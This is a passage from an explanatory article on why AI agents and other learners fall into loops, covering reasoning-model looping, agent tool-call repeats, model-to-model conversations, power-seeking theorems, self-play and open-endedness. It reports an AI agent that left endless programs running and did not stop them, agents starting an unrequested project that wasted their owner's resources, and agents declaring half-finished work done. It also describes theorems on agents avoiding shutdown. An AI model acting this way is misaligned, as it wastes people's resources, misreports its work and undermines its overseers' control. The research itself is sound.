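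In one problem, twelve letters are paired at random to form two-letter words. OpenThinker3-1.5B counted the possible pairings correctly, then endlessly repeated that each word has its letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut the text off where the final loop began and had both OpenThinker3-1.5B, the student, and its teacher model continue it greedily, five times each. The student looped every time and the teacher never did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. By GPT-5's count, 34 of the teacher's continuations contained a key insight into the problem, compared with one of the student's. Both models were given the same problem and text, so the student's loop came from its lack of skill.

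### Why a student turns back

Pipis and colleagues built an artificial task to show how a lack of skill leads to looping. A walker goes from a starting point to a junction with five paths, only one of which leads to the goal. A teacher produces example walks by moving one step toward the goal with probability 0.7 at every point and returning to the start with probability 0.3, as a person working on a proof sometimes starts over. A student learns to predict the teacher's next move.

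Returning to the start is easy to learn because it works the same way in every maze. The right path at the junction differs from maze to maze, and the student may be unable to tell which it is. If so, the best it can do is match the overall frequencies in its training data. It gives returning to the start a probability of 0.3 and splits the remaining 0.7 equally among the five paths, since each is right in a fifth of the mazes, so each path gets 0.7/5 = 0.14. In general, if the teacher turns back with probability p and the student can't distinguish n ways forward, each way forward gets (1 − p)/n.

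Under greedy decoding, the teacher always takes its most likely move, which has a probability of 0.7, and walks straight to the goal. The student also gives going forward a total probability of 0.7, but splits it among several paths with 0.14 each, so its most likely move at the junction is to turn back, which has a probability of 0.3. It returns to the start, walks to the junction and turns back again, forever. With only two paths forward, each would get 0.35 and the student would take one of them. With three, each would get about 0.23 and the student would loop.

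This calculation assumes that the student uses only its present position. A real language model has access to the whole walk so far. The small models that Pipis and colleagues trained could therefore in principle have detected that they were going in circles, but they still looped. Under greedy decoding they reached the goal in only 5.5 percent of mazes, although picking a path at random would have worked in 20 percent. When the paths were shorter, which made the right one easier to learn, the loops almost disappeared.

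### What randomness fixes

A temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Applied to the probabilities above, it gives these chances of turning back at the junction:

| Temperature | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 48% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |

With less randomness, the teacher makes fewer mistakes on its walk, while the student loops more consistently. At a temperature of 1, the student turns back no more often than its teacher, but it still picks the right path on only 14 percent of its visits to the junction.

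Randomness therefore helps the student escape loops but doesn't teach it the correct path. In a version of the task where the teacher sometimes explored wrong paths, the trained model's walks at a temperature of 1 averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The real models behaved similarly. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students mostly stopped looping, but their responses were still much longer than their teacher's.

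Randomness works better when the model's errors are small. In another version, the teacher picks one of the five paths at random, follows it to the end and starts again if it was wrong. This is easy to learn, but a trained model's probabilities are always slightly off. It might give one path a probability of 0.22 instead of 0.2, and it tends to favor the same path on later visits. Under greedy decoding, the model repeatedly took the path it gave the highest probability, and it reached the goal in 44 percent of mazes. With some randomness it succeeded in about 99 percent, and at a temperature of 1 its walks were as short as the teacher's.

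Pipis and colleagues also removed these loops without randomness. They changed the teacher's walks to slightly favor untried paths. A model trained on these walks never took the same path twice under greedy decoding and solved every maze.

Once a loop starts, it can strengthen itself. Real models assign a phrase a higher probability the more often they have repeated it. In the artificial task, making one training example in a thousand an endless loop was enough to produce this effect. The model behaved almost normally early in a walk, but after it had turned back a few times, its probability of turning back again rose toward 1.

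The students' fixed training objective was to imitate their teachers' reasoning, and a student that did this better would have looped less. Reinforcement learning made little difference in the only pair of models that allowed a comparison. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43 percent of its responses, and a version with some additional reinforcement learning looped in 45 percent.

### Repeated actions

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as an agent repeating a tool call with the same arguments and getting the same result. By this definition, an agent that checks its mail every hour is not looping if new mail arrives.

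In one example, an agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches for a server it hasn't visited and finds one at row 3, column 0. It then runs the same search twice more and gets the same answer, because it hasn't marked the server as visited. Later in the run, it marks the server and moves on.

Agents on long tasks often produce more text than a model can take in at once, so the software around the model replaces older steps with a summary. In CodeGym, a set of programming puzzles that agents solve through tool calls, these summaries made loops much more common for Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 percent of tasks when it could see its full history and in 57.3 percent when it had to work from summaries. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 33.1 to 61.9 percent on the tasks long enough to need a summary. Llama-3.1-8B looped in about 44 percent of tasks either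 way.

To test whether missing records cause the repeats, Chen and colleagues took 300 points at which Qwen3-8B was about to act. For each point, they prepared two versions of the history, one with the agent's most recent completed call and its result and one without, and sampled the next action eight times from each version. With the same weights and task, Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 3.3 percent of samples when the record was there and 48.8 percent when it was missing.

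The agent also looped in 29.0 percent of tasks when it could see its full history, so a missing record can't be the whole explanation. With summaries, it repeated a call that was still in view, word for word, in 25.2 percent of tasks, and in another 32.1 percent it repeated only calls that a summary had replaced. The first figure is close to the full-history rate, so summarizing seems to add loops mainly by hiding what the agent has done. Summaries that listed every action taken didn't help much, and one such format led to loops in 62.7 percent of tasks.

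### Situations that look alike

Researchers described the basic problem decades before language models. A memoryless policy, which chooses each action using only the agent's current observation, is good enough when the agent sees the full state. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) showed that such a policy can fail badly when two states look the same.

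Their example works like a pair of identical rooms, each with a left and a right door. In one room only the left door opens, and in the other only the right one does. Going through a door earns 1 point and leads to the other room, while trying a locked door loses 1 point. An agent without memory that doesn't choose at random has to try the same door every time. It gets through at most once, then finds itself in the room where that door is locked and keeps trying it forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are:

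| Policy | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| Always try the same door | −8 at best |
| Choose a door at random | 0 on average |
| Alternate between the doors | 8 at worst |
| Know which room it is, and open the right door | 10 |

All four agents have the same goal of earning points. The first is stuck, and it could escape by remembering only which door it tried last. Choosing doors by coin toss would also free it, but it would then waste half its attempts.

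According to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, memoryless policies can do fairly well in many settings where the agent sees only part of the state, although Michael Littman proved that finding the best one is NP-hard.

A language model that works from a summary can face the same problem as the agent between the rooms. If the summary reads the same whether or not the agent has already run a search, it gives the agent no reason to act differently after the search. Chen and colleagues derive a limit on how many actions such an agent can take while rarely repeating itself. Suppose that, given what the agent can see, any action it takes has at least a 20 percent chance of being a repeat. To average no more than 0.1 repeats per task, the agent can take at most 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 actions per task on average after the first summary, which means doing almost nothing.

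The rooms also help explain why randomness helped these agents less than it helped the reasoning models. A random choice can get an agent out of a loop, but it doesn't restore the record of what the agent has tried. At a temperature of 0.7, Qwen3-8B solved 29.3 percent of tasks, compared with 25.1 percent under greedy decoding, but it looped slightly more often, in 63.3 percent of tasks.

### Training an agent on its own loops

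Chen and colleagues' remedy, also called DeLoop, trains the model on the agent's own runs. Whenever the agent repeats a call, the method looks for the first later action in the same run that differs from that call and isn't itself a repeat. In the server example, that action is marking the server as visited. Training then makes the model more likely to choose the later action, and less likely to repeat the call, given the same history it had when it repeated the call. The method doesn't use information about whether the agent solved the task.

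Given the same tasks and the same kind of summary, Qwen3-8B looped in 57.3 percent of tasks before training on 8,000 such pairs and in 6.1 percent after. Its steps per task fell from 15.00 to 4.67, and its success rate hardly changed, going from 25.1 to 25.9 percent.

Part of the drop came from the trained model stopping sooner. At points where the original model had looped, the trained one declared the task finished 24.0 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent before training. But it also repeated itself less while it was still working. Repeats fell from 22.3 to 4.1 percent of all actions taken between the sixth and tenth steps. On the 164 tasks that the trained model usually answered within four steps, both versions solved 30.1 percent, though the original took 13.0 steps on average and the trained one 2.7. The extra steps therefore did not raise the original model's success rate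 on these tasks.

Agents that loop fail more often. When working from summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48 percent of the tasks in which it looped and 12 percent of the others. But hard tasks could cause both the loops and the failures, and Qwen3-8B solved almost no additional tasks when most of its loops were removed. Larger models gained more, with success rising from 45.1 to 52.3 percent for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7 to 44.8 percent for Qwen3-32B. This suggests that loops had been using up steps those models could have used productively.

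The remedy works less well in some environments. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on pairs from several kinds of task still looped in 83.5 percent of tasks, down from 96.5 percent before training. Its success rate fell from 3.5 to 1.5 percent.

This training might give the model a new goal, to avoid repeating itself. The test in which Chen and colleagues removed a record from the history avoids this problem because it didn't change the model.

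Blocking repeated calls does little to stop agents from attempting them. When the software returned the earlier result with a warning instead of running a repeated call, Qwen3-8B still attempted a repeat in 71.3 percent of tasks, about as often as without the block.

### An agent that chooses its own tasks

If fixed goals made agents repetitive, an agent free to choose new goals should repeat itself less. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built such an agent from a small model, Qwen3-4B. In each run it proposed a task, carried it out with tools for reading and writing files, and saved notes for later runs. In its instructions, they encouraged it to be curious and explore its surroundings.

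When exploring, the agent often got stuck in a loop of reading the same files. It also repeated whole tasks. Sometimes it didn't record that it had finished a task, or recorded the result without the task, and then proposed the same task in the next run. The tasks varied most when Nachkov and colleagues encouraged the agent to record each task together with its actions and their outcome.

Left alone over many runs, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, checkers for leap years and prime numbers, and several programs to recognize perfect numbers and squares. These are common exercises in the text that language models learn from. When a user asked for something more original, the next run was different, but the agent didn't save the request, so the effect didn't last.

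The agent in this study could adopt a new goal in every run but still repeated itself, much as a bored agent with a finite memory does. Better notes helped it more than the freedom to choose its goals did. The study is small and reports observations instead of measurements, and a stronger model might choose better goals.

### Conversations that converge

Conversations between two copies of a model also tend to converge on similar content when they have no set topic. In 2025 Anthropic reported that copies of Claude Opus 4 left to talk to each other drifted into what it called a "spiritual bliss" state. According to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), more than 90 percent of these conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with very few words. One proposed explanation is that each copy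 replies slightly more enthusiastically than the other did, so a small tendency grows with every turn.

Later studies found the same behavior in models other than Claude. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had copies of several models talk for 60 messages, and several of the models converged on the same state. The state wasn't obviously harmful, since the models gave their safest answers to test questions after conversations that had reached it.

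Ko and Geiping had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and mapped each response to a point in a space where similar texts are close together. Conversations between copies of one model began in much the same region as those of other models, then moved toward a region typical of that model. This also happened when neither copy had a side to defend, and repeated runs ended in similar regions. When different models talked, some pulled their partners toward their own style. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

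One of their measurements is weaker evidence of separate end regions than it looks, and the repeated runs are better evidence. For each model, they divide the average squared distance between its final responses and those of the most similar other model by the spread of its own final responses. Every model scores above 1, which they take as a sign that the end regions are separate. But the average squared distance between two groups equals the sum of both groups' spreads plus the squared distance between their centers, so the score can never be below 1. Two models with identical sets of final responses would each score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that.

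This kind of convergence is looser than a cycle, since the sentences can still be new. Ko and Geiping also cite an experiment that did produce a cycle, in which a model repeatedly paraphrased its own paraphrases and ended up alternating between two versions.

It is hard to call these models stuck, because it is unclear what goal a chatbot has when nobody has asked it for anything. Training may also have left them with a lasting goal of pleasing others. Two copies could satisfy that goal by praising each other, in which case they would have settled rather than become stuck. The conversations show that a model can become repetitive without an assigned task, but they don't show that it has no fixed goal.

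### Four attempts to start a loop

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents their own computers, email accounts and long-term memory, and had twenty researchers try to make them misbehave. Two agents kept answering each other in a chat channel, with a user stepping in every few messages to keep the exchange going. Their owner panicked and shut one of them down.

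The researchers then tried to create a loop on purpose, with two agents named Ash and Flux:

1. They asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. It checked for about three minutes and stopped.
2. They asked Ash to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so that every check would change the file. Ash wrote two small programs that would do this forever, reported that the setup was complete and moved on.
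3. They asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and began posting its source code to compare itself with its supposed twin. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.
4. They told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens.

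The fourth attempt produced the longest exchange, but the conversation didn't become repetitive. The agents began designing rules for coordinating with each other and wrote them up as a skill that agents could use. The instruction to keep replying never changed, and it led to a project nobody had asked for. The conversation was also rather slow, at under 7,000 tokens a day. Shapira and colleagues treat it as a waste of the owner's resources. That is a fair criticism of an instruction with no end point, whether or not the agents repeat themselves.

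The second attempt did create endless loops, but they were in ordinary programs that Ash had left running. When a user asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly described the waste but didn't stop the programs.

These agents more often stalled than repeated the same actions. They could schedule their own work and list their next steps, but they rarely did. Instead, they asked people for instructions, even when told to act on their own. Faults in the scheduling software may partly explain this.

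### Holding on to a goal for longer

None of these studies compared the same agent with a fixed goal and a changing one, so the evidence is indirect, but all of it suggests that fixed goals aren't the main cause of repetition. Agents looped less on an unchanged task when they had more skill or a record of what they had done, and Nachkov and colleagues' agent repeated itself even though it had a new task in every run.

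Agents can also pursue one task for much longer than they used to. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, cites measurements in which the length of tasks models can complete has grown roughly exponentially across recent generations. The surveyed papers repeatedly find that the same model can finish longer tasks when the software around it is better. Teams of agents have completed computer-checked proofs of single theorems after weeks of work, although people directed them and may have rescued agents that got stuck.

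According to the survey, agents on long tasks still lose track of earlier decisions, declare half-finished work done and drift from the goal they were given. An agent that drifts or stops early has abandoned its goal too soon, and being able to change that goal would not help it finish.

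## How fixed objectives keep producing new behavior

A fixed goal produces new instrumental goals when circumstances change, as when the manager's paperclip factory runs out of ore. If nothing ever changed and the manager already knew the best method, no new instrumental goals would arise. Pursuing a fixed goal therefore becomes routine unless something else prevents it, such as a changing world, a better opponent, more to learn or a very large problem.

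### Keeping options open

Agents with very different goals may need some of the same means, such as money or staying switched on. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this idea into a theorem. In their main example, an agent has three choices and can't go back on any of them:

- **Off:** the agent enters a single state and stays there forever.
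- **Left:** the agent reaches a pair of states. It can stay in one of them or alternate between the two, but it can't stay in the other.
- **Right:** the agent reaches another pair of states and can stay in either one or alternate.

Suppose the agent maximizes its average reward per step over an endless future, and one of these five states has a reward of 2, another has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. Going right is best in 8 of the 20 possible assignments, going left in 5 and switching off in 4. In the other 3, two choices tie.

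The result holds because the agent can do anything on the right that it can do on the left. Swapping the rewards of the two pairs turns every arrangement that favors left into one that favors right. The reverse sometimes fails, because the agent has an extra place to stay on the right, so arrangements that favor left never outnumber those that favor right.

The general theorem compares two actions, A and B, in a finite Markov decision process. Suppose that A offers a copy of every future that B offers, apart from the names of the states, and that the agent can reach these futures only through A or B. Then, of all the ways to shuffle any reward function's values among the states, at least as many favor A as favor B. This is the sense in which "most" reward functions favor keeping options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) shows that in a small example,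 at least three quarters of the shuffled versions favor avoiding the off state, whereas the original theorem guaranteed only half.

Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in a state as roughly the best reward it could get from there, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the off state is worth 1/2 on average. The pair on the right is worth 2/3, because the agent can pick the better of two states. But more power doesn't always make a move better. In another of their examples, the move that leads to less power is best for two thirds of such reward functions.

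An agent that keeps its options open may also stop using them. In all 8 arrangements that favor right, the agent goes to the state worth 2 and stays there forever. In a related result from the same paper, agents that maximize average reward tend not to end up in any particular one-state loop, such as idling in the center of a room, but they may well end up idling somewhere else. The theorem is evidence against the idea that an agent with an arbitrary goal would probably switch itself off, but it doesn't show that the agent's behavior stays new.

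The number of options also depends on how the modeler divides the environment into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. In each one it does something like counting sheep, so it has a vast number of options but almost no variety in its behavior. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see these states as nearly the same and value them similarly. But then the number of states is no longer a good guide to what the agent will do, which also weakens the original argument about shutdown.

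The theorem shows even less about trained agents. It concerns optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, and Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal. It also gives every shuffled reward function equal weight, although designers choose reward functions for a purpose. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on its own values, not shuffled versions of them, so an agent that most values being off will switch itself off. Turner later argued that training needn't produce an agent that wants reward, which is another reason to be cautious about applying the theorem to trained agents.

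### Opponents that improve

In a contest, the goal of winning can stay the same while a better opponent changes what it takes to win. AlphaZero learned chess this way, by playing against itself. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) used self-play to train simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' reward was the opposite. For the first 40 percent of each game, the seekers couldn't move and neither side gained or lost points, so the hiders had time to prepare.

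The agents could move objects and lock them in place, but they earned nothing directly for doing so. Over hundreds of millions of games, they went through six stages:

| New strategy | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| Hiders build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place | After about 25 million games |
| Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | After another 75 million |
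| Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them | After another 10 million |
| Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter | After about 380 million in total |
| Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later |

Baker and colleagues expected the ramp defense to be the last stage. Riding a box works because the simulation lets an agent move while standing on a box and holding it. Once the seekers could do this, hiders who kept using their old defense lost more often, so their unchanged goal gave them a reason to change their behavior.

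Competition also directed the hide-and-seek agents toward useful objects. For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained other agents with a reward for reaching rarely visited states. When the description of a state included only the positions of the boxes, they moved the boxes a great deal. When it also included details such as rotation and speed, they moved the boxes much less, because they had many other ways to reach a new state. The hide-and-seek agents learned to use the boxes without researchers having to select the relevant details for them.

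The sequence of strategies depended on more than the reward. When Baker and colleagues varied the arena less from game to game, fewer stages appeared. They also say that the arena limits the possible strategies and probably doesn't allow a seventh stage, so agents that learn faster may only reach the last stage sooner. *AgentGarten* (2026) describes a version with one hider and one seeker, in which a pretrained agent reviews what happened and revises its written playbook. The agent quickly arrived at similar tool use and counter-strategies, without the long trial and error of the 2019 agents.

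Opponents that train against each other can also cycle through the same strategies. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains when this happens. Simple self-play trains each new version of a player to beat the latest one. This works if every player v has a rating f(v) and its advantage over another player w is f(v) − f(w), because a version that beats the latest one then also beats all the earlier ones. Rock-paper-scissors has no such ratings. A learner that starts with rock moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock.

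In another of their examples, players occupy positions on a clock face. A player at 3 o'clock beats anyone less than half a turn behind, such as players at 12 and 1, and loses to anyone less than half a turn ahead. A learner who starts at 12 and keeps choosing the best answer to its last position moves to 3, 6, 9 and back to 12. Each new position beats the previous one, but the learner never gets stronger overall. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that a broad class of two-player games splits into a part that ratings can describe and a cyclic part, so many games contain some of both.

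Their remedy is to keep a population of players instead of only the latest. One method, Nash response, finds a mixture of existing players that none of them can beat on average, and trains a new player against it. In rock-paper-scissors, this mixture plays each move a third of the time. A second method, rectified Nash response, encourages players to build on their strengths and ignore their weaknesses, which produces a more varied population. Balduzzi and colleagues tested both on Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited forces among several battlefields, and on a related game. Rectified Nash response did best, and both methods greatly outperformed simple self-play. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) also warns that methods which don't find varied strategies get trapped in cycles that opponents can easily exploit.

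Balduzzi and colleagues describe self-play as mastering a sequence of objectives, since beating one opponent is a different task from beating another. But these tasks are all instrumental goals that serve the same terminal goal of winning. The remedy changes a player's training opponents but not that terminal goal, so the fixed goal didn't cause the cycle. The remedy also doesn't guarantee endless novelty, because once a population contains rock, paper and scissors, there is nothing left to discover in that game.

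### Rewards for learning itself

Another way to keep an agent from repeating itself is to reward it only while it is learning. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has developed this idea in a series of papers, including *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010). His measure of learning is compression progress, which is the number of bits an agent saves when it finds a shorter way to describe what it has observed. If h is the agent's history of observations, the reward is

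L_old(h) − L_new(h),

where L_old(h) and L_new(h) are the numbers of bits the agent needs to describe that history before and after it improves its model.

Suppose an agent hears a tune of 1,000 notes, each drawn from eight possible pitches. Before it notices any pattern, it needs 3 bits to store each note, or 3,000 bits in total. It then discovers that the tune is a ten-note phrase played 100 times. The phrase takes 30 bits and the instruction to repeat it might take 20, so the agent now needs only 50 bits and earns a reward of 2,950 for the bits saved. If it plays the tune again, it earns nothing because it has nothing more to discover.

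A thousand notes chosen at random would almost certainly still take about 3,000 bits to encode however long the agent studied them, so they would earn it no reward either. Rewarding progress therefore avoids the trap of the noisy television. The agent has no reason to stay with noise or with a tune it has mastered, and it earns the most by looking for something it doesn't yet understand but can learn.

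For this to work, the agent has to lose reward when it forgets. If it loses 2,950 points by forgetting the tune, then forgetting and relearning it gains nothing overall, as with potential-based rewards. If the agent were rewarded for progress but not penalized for forgetting, it could forget and relearn the same tune forever, as the bicycle agent kept riding in circles.

The agent may also mistake a difficult pattern for noise. The digits of π look random, but a short program can produce any number of them. A learner that hasn't found such a program makes no progress, so it has a reason to move on even though a large reward is available. More patience would help, but an agent that is too patient will waste time on real noise, and no program can always tell whether a sequence has a shorter description.

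The agent's fixed goal of learning can keep producing new behavior only as long as the world contains new things it can learn. The total reward from a history that takes 3,000 bits to describe can't exceed 3,000, and in a finite, predictable world the agent may eventually understand everything it could observe. Every action then earns zero reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer moving to standing still.

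### Large problems and endless ones

A single problem can occupy agents for weeks. In 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. In a larger project, described in the company Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of a large family of symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents' work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

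In a project like this, the final theorem stays the same but the immediate task keeps changing, because each gap in the argument requires a new intermediate result. Proving the same result again doesn't advance the proof. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the boat could earn more points by hitting the same targets each time they reappeared.

These projects are good evidence that one fixed target can require years of varied work. They are weaker evidence about agents with fixed terminal goals, because the mathematicians had many other goals and could have given up at any time. The targets were also finite, so an agent that wanted only the proof would have nothing more to do once it was complete.

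*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a definition of bandit problems that never end. It defines the "bit-equivalent" of a reward as how much an agent needs to know about its world to earn that reward on average. A bandit is open-ended if some agent can keep improving so that the bit-equivalent of its reward grows in proportion to time.

Ordinary bandits don't meet this definition. With eight arms, three bits are enough to identify the best one, however long the agent plays. Even with infinitely many arms whose mean rewards are independent, the average over a million tries is at most about 20 bits.

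Zhu and Van Roy's "insatiable" bandit can be pictured as an endless row of switches. At each step, the agent chooses which ones to turn on and sees only the total reward, with some random error. Each switch adds or subtracts a fixed amount whenever it is on. These amounts average −1, and only about 16 percent are positive. Once the agent knows a switch's amount, it can leave the switch on if the amount is positive and off if it is negative. Each switch it learns about therefore raises its reward by about 0.08 per step on average, and there is always another switch to learn about.

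An agent that considers only the first 100 switches can use at most 100 bits of information and eventually stops improving. Ordinary Thompson sampling also fails, because it guesses the values of all the switches at once and would turn on infinitely many it knows nothing about. Zhu and Van Roy prove that Thompson sampling works if the agent starts with a few switches and considers more over time. There is still always more to learn in a variant where every step earns either 0 or 1, so the reward doesn't have to grow without limit.

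A fixed reward function can therefore require an agent to keep learning new things forever. The proof depends on an infinite world and a designer who decides how quickly the agent should consider more switches, and the definition so far covers only bandits. An observer might also find the agent's behavior monotonous, since all it does is test more switches.

### What counts as open-ended

Whether that agent keeps doing something new depends on the definition of novelty. Sigaud and colleagues require only that an observer keeps finding something new. They point out that an observer with low standards would consider an agent open-ended if its goals were to count to higher and higher numbers. To exclude such cases, the observer could demand something "interestingly new", or the definition could require the agent to invent new kinds of goals as well as new examples of one kind.

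Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add a test of whether the observer can learn. The observer watches a system produce a sequence of things, such as designs or game strategies, and tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting item T after seeing the first t items. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

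1. **Novelty:** for any fixed t and any later item T, there is an even later item T′ that is harder to predict, so ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
2. **Learnability:** seeing more items makes any later one easier to predict, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

Counting fails the novelty condition once an observer has worked out the rule, because they can predict every later number. A noisy television also fails it once the observer has learned how often each color appears. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated kinds of noise, the pictures may stay novel, but the television fails the learnability condition because earlier channels don't help the observer predict later ones. Whether something is open-ended also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs might be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse couldn't learn from it and a superintelligent alien would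 find nothing new in it.

By this definition, Hughes and colleagues consider AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, open-ended for human observers. During training it found strategies that surprised experts. People could improve by studying these strategies, but AlphaGo kept finding new ones that beat even people who had studied the earlier ones. Its goal of winning never changed, so a fixed goal is compatible with open-endedness in this sense.

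Hughes and colleagues count a system as open-ended even if it produces novelty only for a limited time. One of their examples is AdA, an agent that learns to solve tasks drawn from 25 billion variants in a simulated world. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, which they attribute to limits on the variety of tasks and the size of the agent's network.

Zhu and Van Roy object that an agent's behavior can be novel and learnable without the agent improving. For example, a program could keep inventing new and understandable ways to lose at Go. Their definition avoids this problem by counting only information that the agent needs to earn more reward, but it ignores whether anyone finds the behavior interesting.

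Some researchers treat a fixed objective as a sign that a process isn't open-ended. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) contrasts open-ended innovation with "closed-ended intelligence", where the task, vocabulary, objective and method of checking results are fixed in advance. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) attributes the view that open-ended search has no explicit end goals to Sigaud and colleagues, although their core definition requires only continuing novelty. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that novelty search can't have a fixed objective because its target constantly changes. But the rule for measuring novelty stays the same, much as the goal of winning does in self-play.

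Part of this disagreement is about what "open-ended" means. If it means having no fixed objective, an agent with a fixed goal can't be open-ended, but it might still keep doing new things. It could also invent new concepts and new ways to test its ideas without changing its terminal goal.

### Whether evolution has a fixed objective

Evolution has produced new forms of life for billions of years, and researchers disagree about whether it did so under a fixed objective. On one view, natural selection always favors leaving more descendants. New forms keep appearing because the environment changes, and each species' environment includes all the other species. Baker and colleagues compare their hide-and-seek players to organisms in this kind of arms race.

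Stanley and Lehman, who criticize ambitious objectives, see evolution as a search without a target. Nothing in nature selected early fish for being a step toward humans. Lisa Soros and Stanley proposed conditions for open-ended evolution that fit this view, as Hughes and colleagues report. Individuals must meet some minimal criterion to reproduce, and their evolution must create new ways to meet it. For example, the evolution of trees allowed other species to survive and reproduce by living in them.

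The description "leave more descendants" stays the same, but what it requires depends on what other organisms do. Male side-blotched lizards in California follow three mating strategies, and as in rock-paper-scissors, each does well against one of the others and badly against the third. Biologists have watched the most common strategy change in a repeating cycle. Selection for descendants can thus produce a cycle in one species while life as a whole keeps producing new forms.

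Evolution is also not an agent. It has no beliefs or plans, and the organisms it produces mostly pursue food, safety and mates rather than as many descendants as possible. Evolution can show what happens under a constant selection rule, but it is only indirect evidence about how a mind with a fixed terminal goal would behave.

Most early evolutionary algorithms, which simulate evolution on a computer, disappointed researchers by converging to a fixed point or a cycle, according to Sigaud and colleagues. Many of these programs applied a constant selection rule, but nature arguably does too, so a constant rule can't explain why they stalled and nature didn't. Researchers therefore began to ask what else evolution needs to keep producing new forms, and many of them looked to the environment.

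## Arguments that an intelligent agent must be able to change its ends

Some philosophers and scientists argue that an intelligent agent must be able to change its terminal goals, or ends, to avoid becoming bored, rigid or uncreative. They think minds differ in this way from natural selection, which may have followed one constant rule for billions of years and still produced new forms of life.

### Boredom and the endless life

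In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams wrote about Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek and an opera by Leoš Janáček. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for 300 years. She has become cold and indifferent, and says that singing and silence are the same to her. She refuses another dose and dies. As Mitchell-Yellin (2021) explains, Williams thought she was bored because everything that could happen to her and make sense to her had already happened. He believed that anyone who lived long enough would end up the same way:

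1. A person who lives forever either keeps the same character or changes it.
2. Only a limited range of experiences can mean anything to a constant character. An endless life would use them up, and the person would then have no reason to go on.
3. If the person's character changes enough to avoid this, the later life no longer serves the aims that made the earlier person want to live on.
4. So nobody has good reason to want to live forever.

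The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied to the second premise in 1994. Some pleasures, such as climbing a mountain to prove that one can, are complete after one experience, but people can enjoy good food or music repeatedly if they take breaks. The third premise is also doubtful, because people change their jobs, tastes and opinions over a lifetime and still care what happens to them later.

Williams's argument doesn't carry over to an agent with a fixed goal, even if he was right about people. Makropulos has lost her ends, since nothing matters to her any more. An agent with a fixed goal can't lose it in this way, so it has a reason to go on for as long as it can serve that goal, even if it repeats one routine for a million years.

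Harry Frankfurt thought that lasting ends protect people from boredom. In *On the Usefulness of Final Ends*, first published in 1992, he argued that final ends are useful as well as valuable in themselves, because they give people something worthwhile to do. Without them, he thought, nothing people did would seem important and they would be bored. But pursuing a valued end can also be boring if it takes too much dull routine, according to Knowt's *Notes on Doing Valuable Time*, a summary of a book by Cheshire Calhoun.

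### Boredom as a signal to change ends

Elijah Millgram replied to both philosophers in 2004. He pointed out that people can have things to do for their own sake, even very important things, and find them completely uninteresting. In his view, boredom exists to move people on to new ends. His argument is roughly this:

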